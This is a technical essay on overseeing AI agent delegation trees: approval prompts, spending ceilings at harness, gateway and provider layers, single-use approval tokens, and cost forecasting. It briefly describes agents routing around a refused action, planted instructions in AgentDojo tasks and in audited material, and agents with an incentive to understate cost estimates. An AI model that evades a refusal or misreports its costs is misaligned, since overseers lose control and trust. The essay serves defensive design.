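Rules written in advance did badly in one direct test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the ten that a model referred to them, which included all seven overreaching actions. A third wrote four standing rules before the agent started. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, according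 to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as prompts, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

That result and the 17% refusal rate early in a session are evidence against prompts as well as rules. Making prompts rarer probably helps, but a person who misses five dangerous commands in six still won't be a reliable safeguard. It is better to remove capabilities that a job doesn't need. The auditors need to read 40 files and write reports. With read-only tools and no internet access, they could do that without prompting the user, who could give full attention to one launch screen listing the files and tools.

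Some jobs need risky actions, and the user should approve each one separately, even after approving the plan. Suppose the audit finds a live password in the code and the orchestrator proposes to cancel it. That could take a production service offline, and nobody could have judged the risk before the audit found the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt show whether and how the action can be undone. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, since agents often respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. For example, a user who refuses to let the orchestrator cancel the password may also need to forbid it from disabling the account.

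Developers may want a similar gate for resource use. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to check in when time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

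## Where the cost check belongs relative to other approvals

Some requests need both money and a person's permission. The harness can check the budget first, ask for permission first, or ask a person to approve both at once. The order affects how often it prompts people. If the harness treats permission for an action as approval to spend, it has no effective spending limit.

### One request, three designs

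Suppose the 40-file audit has spent $16 of its $20 limit when a sub-agent finds what looks like a way to log in without a password. To confirm it, the sub-agent asks to start 30 helpers, at 40 cents each, to try variations of the attack on the company's test server. The helpers would cost $12, but only $4 is left, and a person must approve any attack on a server.

If the cost check runs first, the harness compares the $12 request with the $4 balance and rejects it without prompting the user. If the error message includes the balance, the sub-agent can submit a smaller request, such as eight helpers for $3.20, and the user then decides about a job that fits under the ceiling. The drawback is that the user may never learn that a fuller test was possible.

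If approval comes before the cost check, the user may weigh the risk to the test server and approve a job that the harness then rejects because of its cost. The approval has no effect, and the user may assume that the test is running.

A developer could fix that by letting an approval lift the ceiling automatically. The test would run and the tree's total could reach $28, although the prompt was only about a server. Claude Code users accept 97% of prompts, so a ceiling that every approval lifted would stop very few of the requests that need approval. It would also restrict harmless actions more than risky ones, because only actions that need approval could exceed it.

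With a joint decision, one prompt shows the planned attack, the $12 estimate, the $4 balance and the new ceiling of $28. The user can approve all of it, allow a smaller test within the $4, or refuse. This gives the user the most information, but it requires someone with authority over both the attack and the budget. A security engineer may know whether the test is safe but have no say over the budget, and if two people must decide, the job waits until both have answered.

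The designs differ only when money is short. For a $3.20 request, all of them lead to a single prompt.

### Six conditions that must all hold

If both checks have to pass, and neither affects the other, the order doesn't change which requests go through. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a design of this kind. Software outside the model lets an action run only if six conditions hold:

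1. The agent is a verified member of the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the authority passed down to the agent, doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions, and fits every budget.
3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
4. If the action could do serious harm, a person has approved it.
5. The software can record the action in a tamper-evident log.
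6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

Budgets and approvals are in separate conditions because a budget limits a running total and an approval covers a single action. The budgets include ceilings on delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost. Agents can't negotiate the budgets, which can only shrink as authority passes down the delegation chain.

To decide whether an action needs approval, the software calculates an impact score,

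*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × reach + *w*₃ × sensitivity,

where each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the weights reflect the organisation's priorities. If the score exceeds a threshold, the action needs an approval token that works once, for that exact action, in that session. Cost isn't part of the score. A $12 job that only reads harmless files could run without a prompt if the budget covered it, while a one-cent deletion might need one.

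A token satisfies only the fourth condition, so it can't raise a ceiling. With $4 left, the $12 attack test couldn't run no matter who approved it. Muruaga's rules call for suspending work that exceeds a ceiling, but ceilings can't rise within a session, so a larger budget would require a new one.

The order of the two checks still determines how many prompts people get. Suppose 100 requests need approval, 30 of them exceed their budgets, and people approve 97% of what they see. If approval comes first, people answer 100 prompts, and the harness then blocks 29 of the requests they approved. If the cost check comes first, they answer 70. About 68 requests go through either way, assuming the number of prompts doesn't change how people answer. It might, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

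Checking cost before seeking other approvals is therefore the better default, and an automatic check takes almost no time. In Muruaga's measurements on an idle computer, 99% of full six-condition checks finished within about a quarter of a millisecond. Those measurements leave out network delays, which would take longer than the check itself but far less time than a person takes to answer.

### What the six conditions cost

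Muruaga used AgentDojo to measure the effect on useful work. In this benchmark, agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Tasks | No controls | Approval always denied | Approval simulated |
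|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Messaging | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when it simulated a person's approval for actions that failed only the fourth condition. Simulated approval therefore recovered 5.3 points, and the other conditions accounted for the remaining loss. Real people would sometimes refuse or take too long, so the loss in practice could be larger.

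In separate runs that forced the agent to attempt each attack, the controls cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. Most of that reduction came from blocking forbidden combinations rather than from the budgets.

None of these tests isolates the cost ceiling. The completion figures come from runs with all the conditions switched on together. One security test does target a budget, but it allows two money transfers and checks that the software blocks a third, so it counts actions rather than what the agents cost to run. A developer can't use the 8.6 and 13.9 points to estimate how much work a $20 ceiling would prevent.

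### While a person decides

The order matters when an approval takes time, because other agents can spend the money in the meantime. Suppose the sub-agent cuts its request to eight helpers for $3.20. With $4 left, the request passes the cost check, and the harness prompts the user for approval, which takes ten minutes. Two other sub-agents keep working at 10 cents a minute each and spend $2, so only $2 remains when the user approves. If the harness relies on its earlier check, the tree can exceed its ceiling by $1.20. Twenty other sub-agents working at the same rate would spend the whole $4 in two minutes.

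Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Checking the cost again just before execution keeps spending under the ceiling, but it can waste the approval, as in the approval-first design. The system can instead reserve the $3.20 before asking the user. The money is then still available if the user approves, but the other sub-agents have only 80 cents to share.

Reserving first also has a drawback, because an unanswered prompt can tie up money that other agents need. If another sub-agent requests $3.20 in the meantime, it has to wait or ask for less, even though the user may later refuse the first request. The reservation should therefore expire. When it does, the harness should also withdraw the prompt, or the user might approve a job that no longer has money reserved for it.

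The wait can also raise the price if the cache expires, as in the earlier example of a slow approval. That would add about 21 cents, so the reservation should be about $3.41.

An approval needs an expiry date and a precise scope too. Muruaga's tokens expire, and each is valid only for the action, target and parameters that the person approved. If the number of helpers is one of the parameters, an approval for eight helpers can't be used to start 30. In tests, the software blocked attempts to reuse a token, use an expired one, or apply one to different parameters. It also deducts from the budgets in a single uninterruptible step before each action.

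Combining these ideas gives a sequence that a harness could follow for each request:

1. Refuse anything that a standing rule forbids.
2. Reserve the estimated cost. If it doesn't fit, refuse, or refer the request to somebody who can raise the ceiling.
3. If the action needs approval, ask for it.
4. After an approval, confirm that the approval and the reservation are both still valid, then run the action.
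5. After a refusal or a timeout, release the money.

Claude Code's permission checks don't include a cost step. Anthropic lists six steps for developers who build on its toolkit. The harness first runs the developer's hooks, which are scripts that can refuse a call. It then checks, in order, the rules that forbid an action, the rules that require a prompt, the permission mode, and the rules that allow an action. The last step is a callback, a function that typically asks a person.

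A developer can check cost first in a hook. But the hook runs before the person answers, so either the hook would have to reserve the money or the callback would have to check the balance again after the answer. A cost check only in the callback would miss any call that an earlier step has already approved, which usually includes the call that starts a sub-agent.

### When work over budget should still reach a person

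Refusing a request on cost alone can be a bad mistake. Suppose an auditor finds a live password for the customer database in a public file and wants $12 to search the access logs for signs of a break-in. An automatic refusal saves the company $8 of overspending, but the company may not learn of any break-in until somebody reads the final report, and may not learn of it even then.

Companies already make exceptions like this for their employees. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* describes how a company can raise a person's monthly limit when a security or service incident begins and restore the old limit when the incident ends. Anthropic suggests allowing the increase only if the company's incident system shows that the person is assigned to a live incident. Employees can also request a higher limit at other times, and an administrator approves or denies the request after seeing their current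 limit and spending.

Agents need the same kind of outside evidence, because an agent's own claim of urgency isn't reliable. A planted instruction could lead an auditor to call any job an emergency, and an auditor that has just found a flaw may overrate it. The harness could refer a request to a person only if an incident is open or a second agent has independently confirmed a serious finding. It should also limit referrals per tree. Otherwise, every request over budget would go to a person, and checking cost first would no longer save anyone's attention.

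Current products handle an exhausted budget in different ways. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for an agent harness, describes a stop with no option to continue. To spend more, the user has to edit the configuration file. Docker reasons that users set a budget deliberately, so a dialog box shouldn't be enough to raise it. The harness does offer to continue when an agent reaches its step limit. TokenOps, a cost-control system described by Microsoft, refuses all further calls from a run until an operator resumes it.

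Docker's approach suits routine jobs, where the worst result is an unfinished report. For the database password, even if the harness refuses the request, it should notify someone with the authority to decide whether to spend the $12.

### Which layer can see the tree

A cost limit can be set in the prompt, the harness, a gateway that handles all of a company's model calls, or the provider's billing system. The table compares these options.

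| Layer | What it has data on | When it acts | Can it tell one tree from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever text the harness supplies | Only if the model complies | No |
| Harness | Every call, and which agent started which | Before a call, or between turns | Yes |
| Gateway | Requests, keys and attached labels | Before the next request | Only if requests carry a label for the tree |
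| Provider account | All usage billed to an account or project | After recorded spending reaches a monthly cap | No |

A limit in the prompt can't enforce anything. Muruaga makes the same point about approvals, arguing that an instruction to always ask before deleting isn't equivalent to a gate in software, because another instruction can override it.

### The harness

The harness starts the sub-agents, so it can add up the cost of a whole tree. Anthropic's *CLI reference* describes a Claude Code setting that caps the dollars spent in a single run, including spending by sub-agents. When the run reaches the cap, the harness starts no more sub-agents and stops any running in the background.

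The cap works only in the non-interactive mode that scripts use. It relies on Claude Code's own cost estimate, and spending can exceed the cap, so Anthropic recommends leaving some headroom. The cap also doesn't count earlier spending when a user resumes a conversation, so a job with a $20 cap could spend $20, stop, and spend another $20 after somebody resumes it.

Docker counts spending across all the messages in a session, which closes that last gap until the user starts a new session. All the sub-agents draw on the same budget. The harness checks spending between turns, so a turn already in progress can push it over the limit. The harness displays a warning when a model has no listed price but adds nothing to the total, so a tree that ran entirely on such a model could never reach its dollar ceiling.

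A harness can also fail to track part of the tree when agents run in separate programs. Microsoft found this while testing TokenOps with a research agent that passed its results to a summarising agent over the network. The two shared a $2 limit, but each program kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The agents already shared a run identifier, so Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger.

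TokenOps still allows some overshoot by default because it checks a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared ledger afterward. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger every time, which adds a network round trip. That delay is probably worth accepting for an agent whose calls take several seconds each.

Microsoft reports that, compared with using no controls, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents in 27 trials, and that the share of runs finishing within the limit rose from 67% to 96%. The test doesn't show how much the ceiling contributed, because TokenOps has ten policies, including limits on loops and on the size of tool results. Finishing within the limit also doesn't mean that an answer was correct, and Microsoft says TokenOps can't determine that.

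### The gateway

A gateway is a server that passes a company's model calls on to the providers. If it holds the only provider keys, agents can't reach a model without it, so it catches calls that a harness would miss, such as those from a copy of the agent program that a sub-agent started by running a command. But requests reach the gateway separately, without the tree of agents that produced them. Calls from 40 auditors arrive mixed with everyone else's, and an ordinary request doesn't identify the job it belongs to.

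A gateway can track a run's spending across several keys if each request carries a label for the run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that caps dollars and calls for each session. Each request includes a session identifier, and the gateway can reject requests without one. Microsoft overstates the problem when it calls the inability to track spending by run a basic limit of gateways rather than a missing feature. Its reason is that gateways count spending by key, while a run may use several keys. Its product comparison lists LiteLLM's budgets only by project and user.

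The caller supplies the identifying label, so a sub-agent that sent a new label would get a new allowance. To prevent this, the harness should add the label automatically and give the model no way to change it. LiteLLM's spending counters also expire after an hour by default, so a longer job could get a second allowance unless the operator extends that period.

Another weakness is that LiteLLM checks the session's total before each call but adds the call's cost only afterwards. Its documentation shows a session with a $5 cap that stopped at $5.0032. That excess is trivial, but the overrun could be several dollars if 16 agents made expensive calls at the same moment.

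Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that can divide spending by any label a company attaches to its requests. Cloudflare's example gives every agent its own budget, which would mean 41 separate budgets in the audit and no limit on their sum. Using one label for the whole job would give the tree a single budget. Cloudflare records costs after each request and warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

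Anthropic's gateway for companies that use Claude caps each developer's spending by day, week or month, according to its *Claude apps gateway spend limits*. A developer with a $100 daily cap could spend all of it on one runaway tree of agents, or start five $20 audits and have nothing left for other work.

If the database of past spending is unavailable, the gateway by default lets requests through after two seconds, so a database failure doesn't stop everyone's work. Administrators can choose to block requests instead, which is safer for unattended agents because nobody is watching the bill while the database is down. The gateway handles unknown models more cautiously than Docker's harness does. It prices them at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a model with no listed price isn't treated as free.

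### The provider's account cap

The provider can stop spending that every other layer has missed, but only on its own models. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly caps for a whole organisation or for one project. When recorded spending reaches a hard limit, OpenAI rejects further requests, though a little extra usage may get through first. All traffic under that limit stops, including trees that are well within their own budgets. An audit that had finished 39 files could lose its final report because somebody else's runaway job used up the limit.

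Anthropic caps each customer's monthly spending according to its usage tier. *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, with individual arrangements for the largest customers. If 40 auditors got stuck in loops and together spent $4 a minute, they would reach the $500 cap in about two hours but wouldn't reach the $200,000 cap within a calendar month. Customers can set lower limits for their whole account and for each workspace within it.

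A spending limit on an account's default workspace may not cover Claude Code use by people who sign in with an account from Anthropic's developer console, but the organisation's overall limit does.

A harness may also treat a customer's tier cap as a temporary limit on the rate of requests, because Anthropic returns the same general type of error when a customer reaches either one. The harness would then keep retrying calls that can't succeed until the next month or until the customer gets a higher cap. It should check the more specific code in the error, which distinguishes the two.

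A company could give each large job its own project and limit, so that the provider could separate one tree from another. That might suit a few big jobs a month, but someone would have to create a project, a key and a limit for each one. The limit also wouldn't cover a tree's total spending across several providers. Torii, which sells subscription management software, points out that each provider's cap applies only to its own traffic. With a $20 cap at each of two providers, one tree could spend $40.

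The layers work best together. A $20 ceiling in the harness limits spending on the audit, a daily cap in the gateway limits the developer's spending, and a monthly cap at the provider limits the damage if both fail. Each outer cap should be high enough that normal work never reaches it, because reaching it will stop many jobs at once.

### Alerts and hard stops

Products use the word "limit" for both warnings and blocks, but OpenAI distinguishes the two. Its spend alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while its hard limit makes requests fail. To create a hard limit, an administrator has to both set a monthly amount and switch on enforcement.

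OpenAI's project limits have switched between hard caps and soft thresholds. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, quoted a settings notice that OpenAI would reject requests over a project's monthly cap, and was pleased that a popular public demo could no longer bankrupt its owner. A later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of the budget as a soft threshold, with requests continuing after the project exceeds it. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed the change and said the documentation was wrong. Torii dates the return of hard caps to 22 July 2026.

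A developer who set a cap in 2024 and has not checked it since may have had no cap for some time. They could find out by setting a very low limit on a spare project and checking whether requests fail.

Alerts are useful when spending builds up slowly. Anthropic's *Set spend limit* describes warnings in Slack when a company has used 75% and 90% of its monthly limit for Claude Tag, which works inside Slack. If those warnings come on the 20th and 25th of the month, an administrator has days to respond. Alerts would be far less useful for one delegation tree. If 40 agents together spend $4 a minute, an alert at 75% of a $20 ceiling leaves 75 seconds before they reach it.

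Software can respond within that time. At about 80% of a run's budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with what it already has. If the next call might still exceed the budget, TokenOps shortens the reply or stops the run. Cloudflare's gateway can also switch to a cheaper model once the main model has used up its budget. These measures may lower the quality of the work, so the final report should tell the user about them, for example that a cheaper model audited the last eight files.

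### Skipping prompts without skipping the ceiling

Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts. Some users will expect it to remove every limit, but choosing not to answer prompts doesn't mean agreeing to unlimited spending. A spending ceiling interrupts the user only if the tree of agents reaches it.

Ceilings matter more when approval prompts are off, because each prompt makes an agent wait, which slows spending and gives the user a chance to notice something odd. Without prompts, 20 auditors can spend $2 a minute for as long as they have work to do.

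Running the agents in an isolated environment doesn't replace a spending ceiling either. Developers often skip approval prompts inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer where a mistaken deletion does little damage. But the agents can't work unless the container lets their model calls out, and those calls are what cost money.

A user who leaves a job running overnight can set a more generous ceiling so that the run doesn't stop at 2 a.m. for lack of $3 and possibly waste the whole night. That risk is the best argument against having a ceiling. If the audit is expected to cost $16 and the user would pay up to $60 to have it finished by morning, the ceiling should be $60. Having no ceiling would mean accepting a bill of any size, which hardly any user intends.

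Claude Code partly follows this principle. The setting that skips prompts is separate from the dollar cap, and a script can use both. When prompts are off, rules that forbid an action still apply, hooks can still block a call, and the harness doesn't automatically approve certain destructive commands. But the dollar cap isn't available in interactive sessions, so a user who skips prompts there would need a hook that tracks spending or a cap in a gateway.

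Claude Code's strictest mode, meant for unattended work, doesn't control spending either. It denies any action that would normally need an approval prompt, but starting a sub-agent normally doesn't need one, so the agent can still delegate. An orchestrator in this mode couldn't run an unapproved command, but it could start hundreds of sub-agents, one batch after another, to read files.

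## How well the cost of delegated work can be estimated

The 40-file audit fits under its $20 ceiling only if each auditor costs about 40 cents, and such estimates are rough. In 2026 tests on coding tasks, forecasts of a single agent's cost made before it started work were typically off by about a third. The error for whole delegation trees is unknown.

### Why the cost is uncertain

An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody knows at the start how many calls it will make. With the token counts and cached prices used so far, an auditor costs 26 cents if it finds nothing suspicious and stops after six calls, but 76 cents if it traces a suspicious function for 20 calls. Retries after failed calls or tests add to the cost, as do any helpers the auditor starts.

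The cost also depends on when an agent reads something, because every later call resends it. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule. If one stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the context and *n* calls follow it, those calls send *n* × *g* extra input tokens. An auditor that opens a 30,000-token file with eight calls left will send 240,000 extra input tokens, which adds about 19 cents. A forecast needs accurate values for both *n* and *g*, because an error in either is multiplied by the other.

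Even a correct token count may not give the right price, because the price also depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. A useful forecast therefore has to estimate output, new input and cached input separately.

### How much repeated runs differ

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Spending more often brought little improvement, because success rates levelled off after the second-cheapest run. In the expensive runs, the models also reopened and re-edited the same files far more often.

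*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found a similar spread in 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same benchmark. The cost of repeated runs with an identical set-up typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If an auditor that typically costs 40 cents per run varied as much, about two-thirds of its runs would cost between 30 and 54 cents. The most expensive of four such runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues measured. The four would almost never differ by a factor of 30, so some combinations of model and task must be much less predictable.

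Costs vary so much between runs that a developer can't tell from a few of them whether a change has saved money. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, running each task ten times on each version. Even with ten runs, a difference of around 10% on a single task could be noise.

Smékal also found that cutting a full specification to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7% overall and by 115% on one task, but didn't change the relative spread in cost between runs. The model's thinking setting had a larger effect. The average run cost 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest. An earlier estimate can therefore be far too low if the orchestrator writes short task descriptions or picks a higher thinking setting.

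Much of the random variation in cost cancels out across a wide tree, which is also why a shared reserve can be small. With a spread of 1.34 per auditor, the total for 40 independent auditors has a standard deviation of about 76 cents, less than 5% of the $16 forecast. But an error in the estimated average cost per auditor carries through to the total. If auditors average 55 cents each, the audit will cost about $22, and adding more files won't reduce the percentage error.

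### How well models predict their own use

Bai and colleagues asked the same eight models to forecast their token use before starting. Each agent could inspect the code and run commands, and had to estimate the job stage by stage. The highest correlation between forecast and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, which are harder to predict, the highest correlation was Kimi K2's 0.38.

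Every model also tended to underestimate its own use. Correlation doesn't detect this error, because a model that always forecast exactly half of its actual use would have a correlation of 1. A harness could correct that model by doubling its forecasts, but real forecasts are also noisy, so scaling them up solves only part of the problem. All eight models date from 2025, but Lin and colleagues found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, also underestimate their use.

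Human estimates of how long a task will take don't reliably predict how many tokens an agent will use. Experts had rated how long each problem would take a developer, but agents used more tokens on 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

Forecasting also costs money. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost 32% as much as the tasks, which would add about $5 to a $16 audit if every auditor made one. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the tasks, while those of two older Sonnet models cost more than twice as much as the tasks.

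### Five ways to make an estimate

Ouyang and colleagues compared several methods on 11,712 recorded runs, covering six models and 240 tasks. Except for the pilot, the table uses their results for GPT-5.4 on coding problems and gives the average error as a share of average total token use. The pilot's figure comes from Smékal and is a median error in dollars, so it is only roughly comparable.

| Method | Data needed | Typical error |
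|---|---|---|
| Records of similar tasks | Costs of finished jobs with the same model and harness | 38% |
| Pilot | One or more trial runs, plus records of how settings affect cost | 36% after one run, 25% after ten |
| The model's own forecast | Access to the files and tools | 32% |
| Planned tree | Number of agents and a cost for each | Not measured |
| Updating during the run | Costs so far, plus records of complete runs | 17%, averaged over the run |

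The records method in this comparison forecast the same cost for every new task, the median cost of past tasks, regardless of what the new task involved. Letting the model inspect the task first reduced the error only from 38% to 32%.

The accuracy of the estimates depended much more on the kind of work than on the method. With the same model, the records method was off by 6% on questions about long documents and by 84% on questions that required searching. This is probably because a document's length sets most of the cost in advance, while the number of searches has no fixed limit. Estimates for an audit of files with known lengths should be closer in accuracy to those for the document questions, unless auditors keep following leads into other files.

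To forecast a total, a harness should use the mean of its records, not the median. If 36 files in an audit cost 35 cents each and four cost $2 each, a forecast based on the median is $14, but the bill is $20.60. The records should also come from the same harness. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their forecaster on one harness and tested it on another, its estimates at the start of a task were slightly worse than using the median.

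#### A pilot

In Smékal's test, a single trial run costing 11 cents cut the median error in cost estimates for an unfamiliar task from 161% to 36%. Nine more runs lowered it only to 25%. The method also relied on data from four other tasks to estimate how the cost would change with the task description and thinking setting.

In the audit, the pilot can be the first few files, so none of the work is wasted. If file costs have a standard deviation of *s*, and the harness uses *n* randomly chosen files to forecast the other *m*, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

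*ms*√(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

Suppose *s* is 20 cents. The standard deviation is then $3.35 after five files and $2.19 after ten. Choosing the files at random matters because a pilot on the five shortest would underestimate the cost, however precise the estimate looked.

#### The planned tree

Multiplying the number of agents by the cost per agent gives $16 for 40 auditors, plus the orchestrator's own cost. A workflow script may set the exact number of agents, or at least limit it, as Tuggle and Chan's claim-checking script did.

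The method is much less reliable when sub-agents can delegate. Suppose each agent starts *μ* sub-agents on average and costs 40 cents. If two more levels are allowed below the auditors, each file needs 1 + *μ* + *μ*² agents on average. If *μ* is 0.5, the audit uses 70 agents below the orchestrator and costs $28. If *μ* is 1, it uses 120 and costs $48. A developer who doesn't know whether auditors will start a helper every time or every other time can't narrow the forecast much beyond a range of $28 to $48.

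No study described here measured the error of a cost forecast on a real delegation tree. Ouyang and colleagues forecast costs only for agents working in sequence, and they switched sub-agents off in one of their two harnesses. They mention Chimera and Pythia, two systems for structured workflows, but these predict output length and so leave out the input that agents keep resending.

#### Updating during the run

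TokenCast, a forecaster built by Ouyang and colleagues, updates its cost estimate after every call. It uses a statistical model trained on finished runs, and its inputs include the size of the last request, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls without progress. It makes no model calls of its own and adds about 33 milliseconds to a whole run. Its estimates during a run were off by an average of 17% of the total cost, compared with 26% when GPT-5.4 updated its own forecast.

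TokenCast's advantage comes from data gathered during the task. At the start of a task, it was on average 2.2% worse than the best alternative. It also needs records of similar tasks. When its training data had no examples of a kind of task, its updates were 47% less accurate than the model's own, but with 20 examples they were 15% more accurate.

### The audit after 24 files

Suppose the audit costs more than planned, and the first 24 of 40 files cost $15, an average of 62.5 cents each. If the remaining 16 files have the same average cost, the total will be 40 × $0.625 = $25, which is $5 over the $20 ceiling. If they cost $1.00 each, the total will be $15 + $16 = $31, which is $11 over.

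Extrapolating from the average is a crude way to estimate remaining cost, but it is hard to improve on. In a simulated warehouse, Lin and colleagues found that it often did about as well as models' estimates.

An estimate based on the average cost of finished files is too low when those files are easier than the rest. This can happen because an orchestrator may send out the short files first, or set difficult ones aside to retry later. Parallel work has the same effect even if the order is random, because quick audits finish first and long ones don't count towards the average until they are done. The harness also has to exclude spending so far on unfinished audits from the cost of finished files.

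Accounting for file length can correct much of this error. If the first 24 files averaged 1,000 lines and the other 16 average 1,600, the audit has cost $15 for 24,000 lines and has 25,600 left. At the same cost per line, the rest will cost $16, which gives the $31 forecast for the whole audit. The actual cost might be higher still, since an agent's cost can grow faster than the length of its task.

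If the files were processed in random order, a $6 miss would be very unlikely. If file costs have a standard deviation of 30 cents, the formula from the pilot gives a standard deviation of $1.55 for the forecast error, and $6 is almost four times that. When costs climb this sharply, the harness should treat the early files as the easy ones and stop relying on the overall average.

The average can also swing widely early in a run. If the first two of 40 files cost $1.00 each, the average gives a forecast of $40. To steady the forecast, the harness can treat the original estimate of 40 cents per file as if it came from, for example, ten finished files. The combined average is then ($4 + $2)/12 = 50 cents, and the forecast is $2 + 38 × $0.50 = $21. The original estimate counts for less as more files finish.

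### Why a range is better than a single figure

Two jobs with the same $16 forecast can carry very different risks. If one will almost certainly cost $15 to $17 and the other could cost anything from $8 to $35, only the first is safe under a $20 ceiling.

The ranges that models give for remaining cost are usually too narrow. On successful SWE-bench runs, the ranges that Lin and colleagues collected contained the true value only 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. The models that solved the most tasks weren't reliably the best estimators.

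Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem at the start of tasks. When models gave ranges that they said were 90% likely to contain the true cost, the ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges, which were adjusted using a separate set of tasks, contained it 82.0% of the time, still short of 90%. They were more than twice as wide as the models' ranges, but narrower ones would have implied more certainty than the data supports.

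### Checking an 80% upper bound

The upper end of the range is often the most useful part for a spending decision. The final cost should fall at or below an 80% upper bound about 80% of the time.

A harness can set an upper bound on cost from its own records. Suppose it has the original forecast and final cost of 50 finished audits. It divides each cost by its forecast and sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. If the 40th ratio is 1.3, then 80% of the audits cost no more than 1.3 times their forecast. The upper bound for a new audit forecast at $16 is therefore $20.80, slightly over the ceiling. Smékal needed a larger factor, 1.9, to cover 90% of cases after one trial run.

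The developer should then test the bound on new jobs, because it was chosen to fit the original 50. A correct bound should hold for about 40 of the next 50. Chance alone could put the count anywhere from 35 to 45, but a count of 30 would show that the bound is too low. Ten jobs are too few for a useful test, because even a correct bound will hold for six or fewer of them about one time in eight.

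A bound of $1,000 would hold for any audit, but it would be too loose to be useful. One way to compare bounds is to charge a penalty of 80 cents for every dollar a job costs above its bound and 20 cents for every dollar it costs below it. Over many jobs, the average penalty is lowest when 20% of jobs exceed their bounds.

If an audit hits its ceiling and the harness stops it at $20, the ledger records $20, although finishing might have cost $30. Counting it as within a $22 bound would make the bound look better than it is, and leaving such jobs out would remove many of the most expensive ones. The harness should count a job stopped at $20 as exceeding any bound above $20 unless good evidence shows it would have finished within that bound. The developer should also check large and small jobs separately, because a bound can hold for 80% of all jobs and still fail for half of the large ones.

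### Who should produce the estimate

Bai and colleagues argue for getting the cost estimate from the agent that will do the work. That agent has access to the files and tools that determine the cost, and a developer doesn't need to build a separate forecaster.

An agent asking for money may gain from a low estimate, because a person is more likely to approve $8 than $12. Once the $8 is gone, stopping would waste the work, so a second request is hard to refuse. The incentive is reversed when agents divide a shared budget, because they gain by asking for too much. In the experiments, estimates ran low even though nothing depended on approval, so the results don't show that models lower their estimates on purpose. Having a second model make the estimate would remove the conflict of interest, but the estimate would probably still be too low.

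A better arrangement is for the agent to describe the work and the harness to estimate its cost. For example, a sub-agent testing a possible login flaw would request 30 helpers and describe what each will do. The harness would look up what similar helpers have cost, multiply by 30, and include an upper bound with the estimate. The agent could still understate the number of helpers, so the harness should refuse to start more than it requested.

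When the records contain no close match for a task, the harness may have to start from the agent's own estimate, but it can still correct for past errors. If similar requests have cost 1.5 times the agents' estimates, the harness should forward a $12 request as $18.

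## Asking for more: how re-authorisation can be designed

When a running job is forecast to exceed its ceiling, a person or a parent agent has to decide whether to stop it, reduce its scope or allow it more resources. This decision is called re-authorisation. A trigger causes the harness to pause the affected work and send a request. Once the person or parent agent answers, the work resumes or winds down. Current products have parts of this process, mainly the trigger and the stop. The complete design below is a proposal, and none of the papers it draws on tests it as a whole on a real delegation tree.

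### How prepaid phone networks do it

Phone companies have the same problem with prepaid customers, because a call or download can outlast the money in the account. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019), also known as RFC 8506, is an internet standard for handling this. Before the service starts, the network equipment sends a request to a credit server. The server prices the request, reserves money from the customer's account and grants a quota, such as a number of minutes or megabytes. When the customer has used the quota, or it expires, the equipment reports the usage and requests more. The server deducts the cost of that usage and makes a new reservation. At the end of the session, it returns any unused money to the account.

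All of this happens between machines, and Bertz notes that nobody needs to prompt the customer. A harness could likewise grant the 40-file audit $5 at a time and renew the grant automatically until the total reached $20. Each renewal would be a convenient time to update the forecast.

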